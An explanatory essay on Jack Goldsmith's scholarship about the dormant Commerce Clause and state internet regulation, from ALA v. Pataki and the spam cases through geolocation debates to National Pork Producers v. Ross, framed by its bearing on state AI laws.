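# Jack Goldsmith on the dormant Commerce Clause and state AI laws

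## The dormant Commerce Clause and the borderless internet

Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, has argued since 2001 that the US Constitution leaves the states much more room to regulate the internet than courts had supposed. His argument concerns the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that burden trade between states. He was responding to cases about websites of the 1990s, which bear on AI because a company that offers an AI model online is in much the same position as a website owner in 1997. It reaches every state at once, and it can object that one state's law will end up governing what it does in all of them.

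Goldsmith came to the subject through a wider debate over whether territorial governments could control the internet. Early writers on the internet, including David Johnson and David Post, held that governments could not, because a provider could send content cheaply into every country, no government could stop it at the border, and a provider under pressure could move somewhere more permissive. Goldsmith's "Against Cyberanarchy" (1998) argued that governments can act on the users, equipment, internet providers and banks inside their own territory, and that this changes the price and supply of content even when it comes from abroad.

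That argument answered people who thought states were unable to regulate the internet. Many judges and scholars had meanwhile concluded that American states were not legally allowed to. Goldsmith responded to them next with Alan Sykes, then his colleague at the University of Chicago, in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (Goldsmith and Sykes, 2001), where they set out to "deflate the emerging conventional wisdom".

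### Four tests

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several States" but does not specify what the states may do when Congress has passed no law. Since the nineteenth century, courts have inferred that the clause limits the states even then, on the theory that the framers gave Congress this power to stop the states from obstructing each other's trade, as they had done under the Articles of Confederation. Judges created this limit, so the Supreme Court's tests define it, and there were four such tests by the time of the internet cases.

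The dormant Commerce Clause mainly bars states from discriminating against out-of-state business. In *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that kept most out-of-state waste out of New Jersey's landfills while leaving them open to in-state waste. The parties disagreed over whether the law was meant to protect the environment or to hold down residents' disposal costs, but the Court held that the purpose did not matter. A state may slow the flow of all waste into its landfills, but it may not put the whole burden on outsiders unless their waste differs in some way besides its origin. Laws that discriminate in this way almost never survive; Goldsmith and Sykes cite a Maine ban on imported baitfish as a rare exception.

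Most state laws treat in-state and out-of-state interests alike. Courts review these laws using Pike balancing, named after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). They uphold such a law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bruce Church grew unusually good cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them 31 miles away in California, in boxes bearing a California packer's name. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack them in Arizona, which would have required a new plant costing about $200,000. The only benefit to the state was that buyers would learn where the good melons came from. The Court found that interest legitimate but very slight, and ruled for the company.

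Extraterritoriality is the claim that a state law is invalid because it controls conduct in other states. The standard case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Healy v. The Beer Institute* (1989). Beer cost more in Connecticut than in neighboring states, so people near the border drove out of state to buy it. Connecticut therefore required brewers, when they posted their Connecticut prices for the coming month, to affirm that these were no higher than the prices they were then charging in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island.

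Massachusetts made brewers post prices on the first of each month for the following month. A brewer who posted a February price there on January 1 had to keep it all February. When the brewer filed March prices in Connecticut on February 6, that Massachusetts price became the ceiling. So no brewer could set a price in Massachusetts without considering what it could charge in Connecticut two months later. If the neighbouring states copied Connecticut's law, a price cut in any of them would permanently lower the ceiling in all of them.

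The Court drew some very broad propositions from its earlier cases. A state may not apply its law to commerce wholly outside its borders, "whether or not the commerce has effects within the State". Judges must look at the law's practical effect, whatever the legislature intended, and ask what would happen if many or all states passed the same law. Goldsmith and Sykes call the ban on reaching outside commerce "clearly too broad", and they seem right, because states routinely apply their law to harmful conduct elsewhere. A federal appeals court, for example, applied Texas privacy law to a magazine published in California. The Court could also have decided *Healy* on a narrower ground. Connecticut's law plainly discriminated, because it bound brewers who also sold in a neighbouring state but left those who sold only in Connecticut free to charge anything. Justice Antonin Scalia voted to strike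 the law down for that reason alone. In 2023 the Court would refuse to find a general rule against extraterritorial laws in *Healy*, but judges in the 1990s took the language at face value.

Under the last test, a state law may be invalid because it subjects firms to regulations inconsistent with those of other states. In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court found that an Indiana law passed this test. The law let the shareholders of certain Indiana companies decide together whether a hostile bidder should get voting control along with its shares. Shareholders and bidders might live anywhere, but each company's voting rules come from the one state that chartered it, so no company would face conflicting rules.

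Taken literally, this test would invalidate much ordinary American law. Goldsmith and Sykes point out that a manufacturer can face strict liability for its products in one state and only negligence liability in another, and that several states may apply different securities laws to the same offering. Nobody thinks the Constitution forbids these differences. So the test needs some account of which inconsistencies matter, and the Court had not supplied one.

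### *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*

In the 1990s New York made it a felony, punishable by one to four years in prison, to use a computer to send a minor sexual material that was "harmful to minors". Material was harmful if it appealed to minors' prurient interest, offended adult community standards for what is suitable for minors, and lacked serious value for them. The law covered both commercial and non-commercial messages. People had a defence if they made a reasonable effort to learn the minor's age, took good-faith steps to keep minors out, asked for a credit card or adult access code, or labelled the material so that software could block it.

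Library associations, booksellers, publishers, internet providers, an artists' website and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the governor, George Pataki. In *American Libraries Ass'n v. Pataki* (1997), Loretta Preska, a federal trial judge in New York, blocked the law with a preliminary injunction, which required her to find that the plaintiffs would probably win. The plaintiffs had also argued that the law violated the First Amendment, but Preska did not decide that question because the Supreme Court was about to rule on a similar federal statute. Her decision therefore rested entirely on the Commerce Clause.

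Judge Preska started by comparing the internet to a highway or a railroad, both subjects on which the Supreme Court had often struck down state rules. The ACLU posted her opinion as *Judge Preska's Ruling Granting a Preliminary Injunction in ALA v. Pataki*.

The ruling rested mostly on facts about how the internet worked in 1997. An internet address located a machine on the network but usually did not reveal where the machine physically was. The owner of a web page could not tell which state a visitor was in or keep New Yorkers out, and the plaintiffs' sworn statements to that effect went unchallenged. While demonstrating the internet in the New York courtroom, the plaintiffs' expert received an e-mail from a colleague who believed she was writing to Cincinnati. New York argued that its law covered only messages inside the state. Preska answered that no such messages existed, since an e-mail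 between two New Yorkers might pass through several other states. She added that a law confined to New York would have been useless in the case that inspired it, in which a man in Seattle had written to a thirteen-year-old girl in Westchester County.

From there she reached the same result by three routes.

**Extraterritoriality.** The artist Rudolf Kinsky testified that he had taken pictures off his web page because he feared prosecution. Preska reasoned that he would have run the same risk if he had lived in California and wanted to show them to a buyer in Oregon, because he could not have put them online for the buyer without making them visible in New York. New York had thus projected its law into other states, and she treated this as invalid regardless of the law's benefits.

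**Pike balancing.** Preska accepted that protecting children is as legitimate a purpose as a state can have. But the law could do nothing about material from abroad, and other New York statutes, which the plaintiffs did not challenge, already covered child pornography and the luring of minors. A state investigator had spent over 600 hours looking into online crime and found two cases of indecent material sent to minors that fell outside the child pornography laws. One turned out to involve two adults, and in the other he never established who had sent the messages. Nobody had yet been prosecuted under the new law. Preska weighed this limited benefit against the self-censorship of libraries, museums and artists around the world and the cost of using the statutory defences. She took her findings on cost from two earlier decisions about the federal statute.

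Preska's concern about inconsistent regulations drew on the Supreme Court's railway and highway cases. Arizona had limited trains to fourteen passenger cars or seventy freight cars, which in practice fixed the length of trains from Los Angeles to El Paso. Illinois had required a curved mudguard on trucks when Arkansas required a straight one. The Court struck down both laws. Preska thought the internet user was worse off than the train driver or trucker, who could avoid the state or change equipment at its border. Even identical laws in all fifty states would not have helped, because what was "harmful to minors" depended on local standards. The play *Angels in America* had won a Pulitzer Prize and two Tony awards, but a production in Charlotte, North Carolina, had led the county to withdraw its arts funding. A teacher who quoted the play in an online discussion could not write a separate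 version for each place.

The balancing argument seems the strongest of these, since New York could show so little benefit from its law. A federal statute that used the same local standards would leave the teacher in the same difficulty, so the argument about those standards is more an objection to vague speech crimes than to state regulation.

### Why the reasoning reached so far

Preska could have relied on New York's poor evidence alone, but she went further and wrote that the internet "must be marked off as a national preserve" and that only Congress could legislate there. Her premises were equally broad, since none of them depended on the material being pornographic. A gambling site, a fraudulent advertisement or a libel also appears in every state at once. If its publisher cannot keep any state out, each state's law on the subject affects what the publisher does everywhere, and under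 *Healy*'s language that was enough to invalidate the law. Goldsmith and Sykes, who quote a journalist's description of the argument as "a nuclear bomb of a legal theory", say it would put at risk state laws on computer crime, consumer protection, spam and professional licensing.

In the ACLU's press release on its victory, *New York Judge Prohibits State Regulation of Internet*, senior attorney Chris Hansen said the ruling in many ways mattered more to business than to civil liberties. He thought legislatures had nearly finished with internet "sin" and were turning to internet commerce, and said the decision "ought to stop that trend in its tracks".

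The trial judge's preliminary ruling did not bind other courts, but some adopted its reasoning. Loudenslager (2003), in *Allowing Another Policeman on the Information Superhighway*, lists decisions against similar laws in New Mexico, Michigan, Virginia and Vermont, along with commentators who concluded that states had almost no power left online. Not all courts agreed. State courts in California and New York upheld laws against luring minors over the internet, and a federal appeals court let Texas apply its motor vehicle code to a website on which Ford sold cars. An early critic, writing in the *Vanderbilt Law Review* (*State Regulatory Jurisdiction and the Internet*), worried less about states intruding on each other than about the theory inviting federal judges to strike down "a broad swath of state law".

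### The case for national rules

The best defence of the national view came from Dan Burk, then a law professor at Seton Hall, whose earlier work Preska had cited. In *How State Regulation of the Internet Violates the Commerce Clause*, Burk (1997) favoured federalism because it makes states compete. Each state can try its own rules, and people and firms who dislike them can vote against them or leave. But Burk argued that this works only when the burdens of a state's rules fall within that state, which they do not online. A firm in Oregon cannot escape a New York rule by staying out of New York, and Oregon's voters have no say in New York's legislature.

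Burk then asked what a sensible business would do if it knew all the state rules but could not tell which applied. If the rules differ only in degree, as when some states require more disclosure about a product than others, the business will follow the strictest. Burk admitted that this might even pass Pike balancing, because consumers everywhere could gain from the extra disclosure. But he objected that the strictest state would then prevent every other state from experimenting with a lighter rule. If the rules conflict, with one state requiring a disclosure that another forbids, the business can follow the majority and accept the risk, or stop trading online, as Burk thought many would.

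He cited some New Jersey securities regulators who took the view that any investment offer visible on a screen in the state had to comply with its law, even if nobody there invested. He also worried about legal costs. The internet had cut the price of reaching a national audience to a few hundred dollars, but ordinary users, unlike large firms, could not afford lawyers for fifty states.

On this view, states could still regulate their own residents. Minnesota, for example, could punish Minnesotans who gambled online. This approach can work for gambling, where residents choose to take part, but it is much weaker against fraud, where it means policing the victims. Burk suggested that New Jersey might make its residents certify that they had investigated an online investment before buying.

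Burk also saw that a state's lax rules can impose costs on people elsewhere. A state might attract businesses by tolerating advertising that borders on deception, and most of the people deceived would live in other states. He favored federal law as the remedy and rejected letting the victims' states regulate the advertiser. But the dormant Commerce Clause applies when Congress has not acted. Until Congress acts, one state's policy will impose a cost on someone in another, whichever way the courts rule. The advertiser in Oregon bears it if New York may enforce its law, and the customer in New York bears it if New York may not. Under *Healy*'s language, only the advertiser's cost counts. Goldsmith and Sykes replied that both belong in the calculation. The rest of the dispute depends on when imposing costs on people in another state violates the Constitution.

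## When a state may impose costs on people elsewhere

Courts sometimes justify the dormant Commerce Clause with Burk's point that outsiders have no vote in the state whose law burdens them. Goldsmith and Sykes think this reasoning would rule out too many laws, because many valid state laws burden outsiders. A court raises a factory's costs when it makes the factory pay for polluting the state next door, and a manufacturer's costs rise when it loses a product liability case in a distant state. The Clause plainly allows both. To tell acceptable costs from unacceptable ones, Goldsmith and Sykes rely on the more common justification for the Clause, that free trade among the states makes the country as a whole better off. Under this approach, a law is objectionable only if its costs to outsiders exceed its benefits at home.

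They agreed with Burk that states should be free to differ. Car exhaust is more dangerous in the Los Angeles basin than on the open prairie, and attitudes to gambling or pornography vary with religion and culture. They also saw no protectionism in the internet cases, since the laws on pornography and spam (unsolicited bulk e-mail) treated local and outside senders alike. The remaining problem was harm that crosses a state border, which they thought neither courts nor scholars had explained well.

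### The economics of external harm

An external harm falls on people who are not party to the transaction that causes it. The usual example is pollution, such as dust from a cement mill. Goldsmith and Sykes treated children who come across pornography meant for adults, and e-mail users who have to delete advertising, as victims of the same kind of harm. Buyers and sellers do not pay for the harm, so they trade more than they would if they had to. The textbook remedy is a tax on each sale equal to the harm it does. Fines, lawsuits and regulations can have the same effect if they are set at the right level. In theory the victims could instead pay the sellers to stop, but scattered victims rarely organise, and Goldsmith and Sykes thought it very unlikely that fifty states would negotiate a solution.

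When a trade harms people in another state, the state where the buyers and sellers live has little reason to interfere, because the trade benefits them. The victims' state has a strong reason, so it is the most likely to legislate. The right penalty works by raising prices and reducing output in other states, so out-of-state costs alone don't show that anything has gone wrong.

The following figures are an illustration and do not come from the article. Suppose that all the buyers and sellers of a product live outside state A, and that each unit they trade does $20 of harm to people in A. Demand is P = 100 − Q and supply is P = 20 + Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units. Without any law, they trade 40 units at $60 each. Buyers as a group gain $800, sellers as a group gain $800, and people in A lose $800, so total welfare is $800. Now suppose A taxes every unit.

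| Tax per unit | Units traded | Buyers' and sellers' gains | A's revenue minus harm | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40 | $1,600 | −$800 | $800 |
| $20 | 30 | $900 | $0 | $900 |
| $40 | 20 | $400 | $400 | $800 |
| $50 | 15 | $225 | $450 | $675 |

A $20 tax matches the harm. Outsiders lose $700, but A gains $800, with $600 in revenue and $200 in reduced harm. A court that looked only at the outsiders' loss would strike down a law that leaves the country better off.

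At $40, the tax stops so much worthwhile trade that total welfare is the same as with no law. But A gains by raising the tax further. Its revenue minus its harm is (t − 20) × Q, where t is the tax and Q = 40 − t/2, and this is greatest at a tax of $50. Total welfare is then $675, which is worse than with no law. Goldsmith and Sykes warn more generally that a state that sees the harm and none of the benefits may correct too much. A state that collects no revenue has even less reason to hold back. If A could only allow the product or ban it, a ban would gain A $800 and cost everyone else $1,600.

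So the useful question is whether a state law's penalty is proportionate to the harm. Goldsmith and Sykes regard Pike balancing as a rough way for courts to ask it.

### Folding the other tests into balancing

Extraterritoriality and inconsistent regulations were still separate grounds for striking down a state law, and Preska had relied on both. Goldsmith and Sykes argued that both are forms of balancing. On their account, the rule against extraterritorial laws means that a state may not impose burdens on outsiders that outweigh the benefits at home.

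They start with *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law on company takeovers. Bidders had to notify Illinois 20 business days before putting an offer to shareholders, and a state official could block an offer as unfair. MITE, a Delaware company run from Connecticut, wanted to buy all the shares of Chicago Rivet & Machine. Only 27% of Chicago Rivet's shareholders lived in Illinois, but the law would have stopped the others from selling too. It could even apply to a company with no shareholders in Illinois.

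Goldsmith and Sykes read the decision as a finding that Illinois had imposed a large burden elsewhere for a small benefit at home. But Justice Byron White gave two separate reasons for the result. The first was that Illinois had directly regulated sales outside its borders, and he reached it without weighing any benefits. The second was Pike balancing. Only the balancing argument won a majority, which supports their reading, while four justices backed the argument about direct regulation. White also wrote that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere, so no benefit offset the burden on their sales. Balancing therefore gives the same answer as a flat ban on extraterritorial laws when outside conduct affects nobody in the state, but a different answer when it harms people there, as in most disputes about the internet.

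*Healy* is harder for them to explain. They think the U.S. Supreme Court considered controlling beer prices in other states an excessive way to protect Connecticut's drinkers from high prices. In the part of the opinion on extraterritoriality, however, the Court asked whether the law controlled sales elsewhere, found that it did, and weighed nothing against that. A footnote gives them some support by calling the overall effect on local and interstate commerce the critical consideration, but it also repeats that laws which directly regulate interstate commerce generally fail without further inquiry.

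Their economics suggests a better explanation of the result. The person who pays too much for beer is a party to the sale, so the harm is not external. Connecticut was trying to get its residents a better bargain by interfering with prices in three other states. Goldsmith and Sykes defend only laws that deal with external harms, so their defence would not cover this one. They also concede that their reading does not fit some of the Court's language, and say only that it fits the outcomes and the general concerns behind them.

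Lea Brilmayer (2022), a law professor at Yale, defended a stricter reading of *Healy* in a later brief to the Supreme Court. She argued that a state may not directly regulate commercial conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders, whatever limits apply when it regulates conduct at home that has effects elsewhere. That line is hard to draw online, because a Californian whose web page reaches a reader in New York has arguably acted in both states.

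Goldsmith and Sykes treat inconsistent regulations in much the same way. They say the cases under this heading involve differences that make compliance more expensive, not one state forbidding what another requires. The two mudguard rules did conflict, but a trucker could still comply with both at a cost. They think the mudguard rule and the limit on train lengths were struck down because the safety benefits were illusory and the costs severe. Differences between states become objectionable only when the cost of complying with them all is clearly out of proportion to the value of letting states decide for themselves.

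### Pornography and spam

Goldsmith and Sykes argued that judges had poorly assessed the two most litigated kinds of internet law. They did not try to prove that any particular law's benefits outweighed its burdens.

On pornography, they thought Preska's facts were out of date. She had relied on findings from 1996, when age checks were scarce and expensive. By February 1999 a single company, Adult Check, had issued about three million identification numbers to adults, and some 46,000 websites accepted them. Websites got the software free and could earn commission on the fees, while users paid about $17. Software that could identify a visitor's state was also appearing, which would let a site apply New York's rule only to New Yorkers. Since the law accepted reasonable efforts, a site that checked ages did not need to worry if a child occasionally got through.

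The price of screening can decide whether such a law is worth having. In the example above, suppose A requires sellers to use a screen that removes the harm completely. Total welfare rises to $1,225 if the screen costs $10 a unit, but falls to $784, slightly worse than with no law, if it costs $24. A tax remained useful until it reached $40 because the state kept the money, whereas money spent on screening is gone. A judge who relies on old screening prices can therefore easily strike down a good law.

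In a 1989 case about telephone pornography, the Supreme Court had already accepted that a seller may have to pay for screening. The Court said that a company could hire operators to find out where calls came from, and that the company bore the burden of meeting different local standards. The case was a First Amendment challenge to a federal statute, so it does not settle what a state may do.

Age checks burdened adults in other states, who had to pay, wait and hand over personal details. Many would leave instead, and the sites would lose traffic. Goldsmith and Sykes reply that these burdens matter more under the First Amendment, and count under the dormant Commerce Clause only if they exceed the local benefits. But they conclude that cheap age checks are enough for the laws to survive a challenge under the Clause, which seems overconfident because they don't quantify the benefits.

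Goldsmith and Sykes are more persuasive about enforcement. They answer Preska's point about foreign websites by arguing that a partly effective law still does some good, and that operators New York cannot prosecute have little to fear from it. Americans in other states were not much easier to prosecute, because a state can extradite only someone who has fled from it. A Californian who had never been to New York was therefore unlikely to go to prison there. These limits made the law less effective than its supporters hoped, but they also reduced the burden that worried Preska.

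They still worried about prison sentences. Deterrence depends on the chance of punishment as well as its severity, so a harsh sentence may be proportionate if prosecutors rarely obtain it. But it is difficult to put a dollar value on a prison term or on the harm to a child, and without both values it is hard to tell whether the penalty is too high.

Spam was different from the web. A website can require information from a visitor before it shows a page, but e-mail goes one way and an address seldom reveals where its owner lives. In 2001 senders had no cheap way to sort recipients by state, so they had to follow a state's rules in every message they sent. Under Preska's reasoning, that should have made the spam laws unconstitutional. Goldsmith and Sykes thought it mattered little, because the laws did not ban spam and senders could comply everywhere for almost nothing. Washington required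 senders to use honest subject lines and not to disguise where a message came from. California required a label, such as "ADV:" for advertising, and a way to opt out.

Their argument had an early success in *State v. Heckel* (2001), decided by the Washington Supreme Court. Jason Heckel, who lived in Oregon, sent between 100,000 and a million emails a week to sell a $39.95 booklet on making money online, using subject lines such as "Did I get the right e-mail address?" A trial judge had dismissed Washington's case against him, fearing that fifty different sets of rules could paralyse the internet.

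The Washington Supreme Court reversed. It cited Goldsmith and Sykes in treating extraterritoriality and inconsistent regulations as parts of Pike balancing. Deceptive spam pushed costs onto other people. The owner of one internet address said a spammer had forged it, and that 7,000 replies had shut down his computers for three days. The court found that the law imposed almost no burden to weigh against these costs, since forging a message takes more trouble than sending an honest one. It also could not imagine any state requiring a misleading subject line.

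Labeling requirements are harder to defend because states can require different labels. Goldsmith and Sykes imagine one state requiring "ADV" in the subject line and another requiring "ADVERT". A sender could include both at little cost, but readers would learn nothing from the second label, so even that small cost would be wasted. They suggest that courts might ask the second state to explain why it did not adopt the existing label, or to accept that label as equivalent to its own.

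In *Ferguson v. Friendfinders, Inc.* (2002), the defendants told the California Court of Appeal that the subject line of an adult email advertisement had to begin with "ADV:ADLT" in California and "ADV-ADULT" in Pennsylvania, so no subject line could satisfy both states. The court upheld California's law because the defendants had not shown that a sender would ever have to obey both laws at once. It added in a footnote that it would expect a sender who had used the other state's label to plead substantial compliance, which is close to the equivalence that Goldsmith and Sykes proposed.

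The California Court of Appeal was less convincing about whether senders could tell which state a recipient was in. The plaintiff and the state's attorney general suggested that lists of addresses sorted by state existed or could exist, and the court faulted the defendants for offering no evidence to the contrary. Goldsmith and Sykes had thought such sorting extremely costly. Unlike them, the court treated extraterritoriality as a separate test, and it found that the law met this test because it covered only messages sent to Californians through equipment in California.

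### Judges, Congress and state experiments

Balancing is usually harder than it was in the spam cases, where compliance cost so little. When a law has substantial costs and benefits, a court has to measure them, and it may not be able to. In the example, a judge would need to know the harm from each unit and how buyers and sellers respond to price. Nobody had measured these things for online pornography. Goldsmith and Sykes acknowledge the difficulty, citing *General Motors v. Tracy* (1997), in which the justices admitted in every opinion that the Supreme Court was poorly equipped to make these economic judgements. Of about forty dormant Commerce Clause decisions in the previous twenty years, they count only two that depended on balancing.

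A test of proportion may therefore have little effect on who wins. If a court cannot measure the costs and benefits, the result depends on who has to prove the case. Under Pike balancing, the challenger must show that the burden is clearly excessive, so states will usually win whether or not their laws do more good than harm. Better information might not change this. If A chooses its preferred tax of $50, it gains $1,250 and outsiders lose $1,375. The country is worse off, but a judge could reasonably hesitate to call a loss 10% larger than the gain "clearly excessive". Courts can use balancing to strike down a law with almost no benefit, like Arizona's order about the cantaloupes, but they are much less likely to stop the moderate overreach that Goldsmith and Sykes themselves expect from a state that considers only the harm.

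They would leave most of this to Congress. They argue that judges should be cautious about striking down internet laws by balancing, though some laws may be bad enough to justify it. World trade rules, they note, do not let judges weigh burdens against benefits in such an open-ended way, and leave that to negotiation between governments. Congress is often slow, but it had shown a strong interest in the internet, and the House had already approved a spam bill. Congress also learns from the states, which can act sooner, and one federal spam bill was modeled on California's law. If courts strike down state laws early, Congress has less experience to draw on, and the harm those laws were meant to address continues while it decides.

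The later history of spam supports them in part. In the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the U.S. Congress found that the states' differing laws did not appear to have worked. It said this was partly because an e-mail address does not show a location, so law-abiding businesses could hardly know which laws to follow. In 2005 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, advised Congress against requiring a label on all unsolicited advertising. The FTC said in a press release, quoted by the website beSpacific, that the labels required by many states and foreign countries had not reduced spam. Goldman's *FTC Votes Against Mandatory Spam Labeling* quotes one of the agency's reasons, that spammers already breaking the law would not obey a labelling rule either.

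As Goldsmith and Sykes had hoped, federal officials learned from the states' experiments. The officials found that labels brought much less benefit than Goldsmith, Sykes and the California court had assumed. The mistake probably did little harm, since the labels cost so little to add, but it shows how easily a court can misjudge the benefits of a law that has barely come into use. Meanwhile, in 2004, the FTC had set a single national label for sexual material, requiring the subject line of every such advertisement to begin with "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:".

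## Sorting users by state, and what Ross changed

Senders of spam could not tell which state an e-mail address belonged to, but websites could use geolocation, which estimates where a user is. The technology was already on sale in 2001, when estimates put its accuracy at identifying a user's state at 80 to 95 percent. At 80 percent, a site that tried to apply New York's rules only to New Yorkers would put one visitor in five in the wrong state. That is accurate enough for advertising, but whether it is accurate enough for obeying a law depends on what happens to a site that guesses wrong.

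Goldsmith returned to the question two decades later with Eugene Volokh, a law professor known mainly for his work on free speech. In *State Regulation of Online Behavior*, Goldsmith and Volokh (2023) argue that the validity of a state internet law should depend largely on whether services can cheaply and reliably tell which state a user is in. They think services now can. Firms combine a user's internet address with Wi-Fi, GPS and cell-tower signals, mostly for their own purposes, such as targeting advertisements, charging different prices and catching fraud. Netflix, for example, streamed *Rick and Morty* in Britain but not in the United States, as its license required. Users can still hide their location with tools such as virtual private networks, though streaming companies keep devising ways to catch them.

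### What follows from cheap geolocation

Goldsmith and Volokh conclude that courts should stop assuming that an online firm finds it harder than a chain of shops to follow different rules in different states. They say a judge should ask what the technology for sorting users by state costs today, and whether the firm that is suing already uses it to make money. They also say sorting errors should not invalidate a law, especially if the law excuses firms that made reasonable efforts.

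Goldsmith and Volokh add the market-structure rule from *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). Maryland had barred oil producers from running gas stations in the state. Exxon, which did both, complained that the law would disrupt its national business. The Supreme Court answered that the dormant Commerce Clause does not protect a firm's preferred way of organizing itself. Goldsmith and Volokh infer that an online company cannot challenge a state law by citing what it would lose if it gave up a single nationwide product.

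Some appeals courts had already begun to reason this way. When California required CNN to caption its online videos, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found no improper reach into other states. CNN could offer the captions to Californians alone, and it already showed different home pages to visitors from different countries. When Kentucky limited price increases during emergencies, merchants on Amazon objected that they would have to cut their prices everywhere, because Amazon made them set one national price. Another appeals court replied that Amazon's choice caused this effect, not Kentucky's law. The ruling was hard on the merchants, who had no say in Amazon's rules, but it shows how broadly the market-structure rule can apply.

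To test their argument, Goldsmith and Volokh imagine a social network in Kansas called SafeBook, which keeps people with criminal records out of the areas that children use. They suppose that Wisconsin forbids discrimination on that ground. If Wisconsin protects only conversations among its own residents, SafeBook can obey by hiding those conversations from everyone outside Wisconsin. If Wisconsin also protects its residents' conversations with outsiders, people in Iowa will meet users whom SafeBook would have kept away from them. Goldsmith and Volokh consider this version of the law a harder case but think it is probably valid too. They accept that Pike balancing might stop one state's law from applying if North Carolina required the exclusion that Wisconsin forbade. They also accept that a small company might face an undue burden where a large one would not.

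### Post's reply

David Post, who had argued in the 1990s that territorial governments could not control the internet, thought geolocation makes the problem worse. *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause: A Reply to Goldsmith and Volokh* (Post 2023) accepts Goldsmith and Volokh's account of the legal tests for the sake of argument but disputes their view of the costs.

He says that finding the user is the easy part. Suppose someone in Bethesda, Maryland, posts a job notice on SafeBook that offers pay "based on age and experience", asks for a photograph and tells Scientologists not to apply. SafeBook must decide whether it may show the notice to a reader in Petaluma, California. It can use geolocation to determine which laws to look up, but somebody still has to read them and work out how they apply. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships, and each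 may have its own rules.

Post also argues that geolocation has increased the total burden. In 1997 a site in Kansas could not sort its visitors by state, so courts did not make it follow New York's indecency law, or by extension Colorado's privacy law. Once the site can sort them, it must either follow every state's law or shut some states out.

This argument seems to conflate two comparisons. The site has more laws to obey only if courts uphold them, so the extra obligations cannot also be the reason for striking them down. In Pike balancing, a court considers the burden of one law compared with not having that law. Geolocation reduces that burden because the site can follow New York's rule in New York and carry on as before elsewhere.

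Post's point about legal research is much better. The expense grows with the number of jurisdictions, not with a site's revenue, so large platforms can absorb an expense that hobbyists cannot. Goldsmith and Volokh concede part of this by making an exception for small firms. But a lawsuit usually challenges one statute, and reading one statute costs little. Courts that take laws one at a time will tend to miss the combined burden of thousands of them, which is a weakness in the method and a reason for Congress to act.

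He also asks why SafeBook should count as being in Wisconsin, and why we shouldn't say instead that its users go to Kansas when they log on. Disney World does not have to treat a visitor from Milwaukee as Wisconsin law requires, even after seeing her driver's license. But that visitor has left Wisconsin, while the SafeBook user is still there, like the customer of a mail-order company, which must follow the laws of the states it ships to. The reasoning of Goldsmith and Sykes suggests asking where the harm falls, which avoids having to decide where a website is.

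Post's last objection is that the default is different online. A lemonade stand in Massachusetts sells only in Massachusetts unless its owner pays to expand, but a lemonade website is open to the whole country unless its owner pays to block people, which Post calls "pay-not-to-play". How much this matters depends on the price of blocking. It matters little to a company that wants customers in every state. A local site with no interest in a national audience is affected more, and would benefit most from a defense for reasonable efforts.

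On the whole, Goldsmith and Volokh are more convincing than Post about large companies, but less so about small ones.

### The pork case

Goldsmith and Volokh published their article while the Supreme Court was considering a challenge to California's Proposition 12. About 63% of the state's voters had approved the measure in 2018. It bars the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs or their offspring if the breeding pigs had too little room to lie down, stand up, stretch their legs or turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost would fall at first on farmers elsewhere. The two farm organizations that sued estimated that the law would raise production costs on complying farms by 9.2%, but they conceded that it treated Californian farmers the same as those in other states.

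Because discrimination was not at issue in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the pork producers argued that earlier decisions had created an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control commerce in other states. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained *Healy* (the Connecticut beer case) and two older New York price cases as cases about protectionism. His reading of *Healy* was close to the narrow ground on which Scalia had voted in 1989.

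Gorsuch also thought the earlier cases could not have meant the broader reading, because it would threaten so many state laws. He wrote that "many (maybe most) state laws" have the practical effect of controlling behavior elsewhere. Income taxes lead people to move, and environmental rules influence where companies build factories. He quoted more examples from the 2001 article by Goldsmith and Sykes: "libel laws, securities requirements, charitable registration requirements, franchise laws, tort laws".

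So the Court used Goldsmith and Sykes's warning about the old language, but it did not adopt their theory. They had treated extraterritoriality as a form of balancing, whereas the Court treated it as a form of discrimination. If an even-handed law imposes heavy costs in other states, those costs count directly under balancing but may not count at all under the Court's approach. In a follow-up essay, *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, Goldsmith and Volokh first say that the Court left no limit on extraterritorial laws beyond the rule against discrimination, and later that it treated the old cases as instances of *Pike* balancing. The first description is accurate, while the second better fits the partial dissent by Chief Justice John Roberts, who thought that sweeping effects in other states were still relevant when a court applied *Pike*.

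### The split over balancing

The justices divided over the farm organizations' claim that Proposition 12 also failed *Pike* balancing. Clarence Thomas, Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Amy Coney Barrett formed a majority with Gorsuch for the parts of his opinion that gave the background, rejected the extraterritoriality rule, described *Pike* as mainly a way to detect hidden discrimination, and closed with a call for caution (Parts I to III, IV-A and V).

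Only Thomas and Barrett joined Part IV-B, where Gorsuch wrote that judges cannot weigh farmers' money against Californians' moral objections to cruelty, and Part IV-D, where he answered the dissenters. Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan, but not Barrett, joined Part IV-C, where he concluded that the complaint did not show a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Samuel Alito, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Roberts, who would have sent the Pike claim back to the Ninth Circuit.

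| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an "almost per se" rule against extraterritorial effects? | None | All nine |
| Can judges weigh economic costs against moral and health benefits? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Did the complaint plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |

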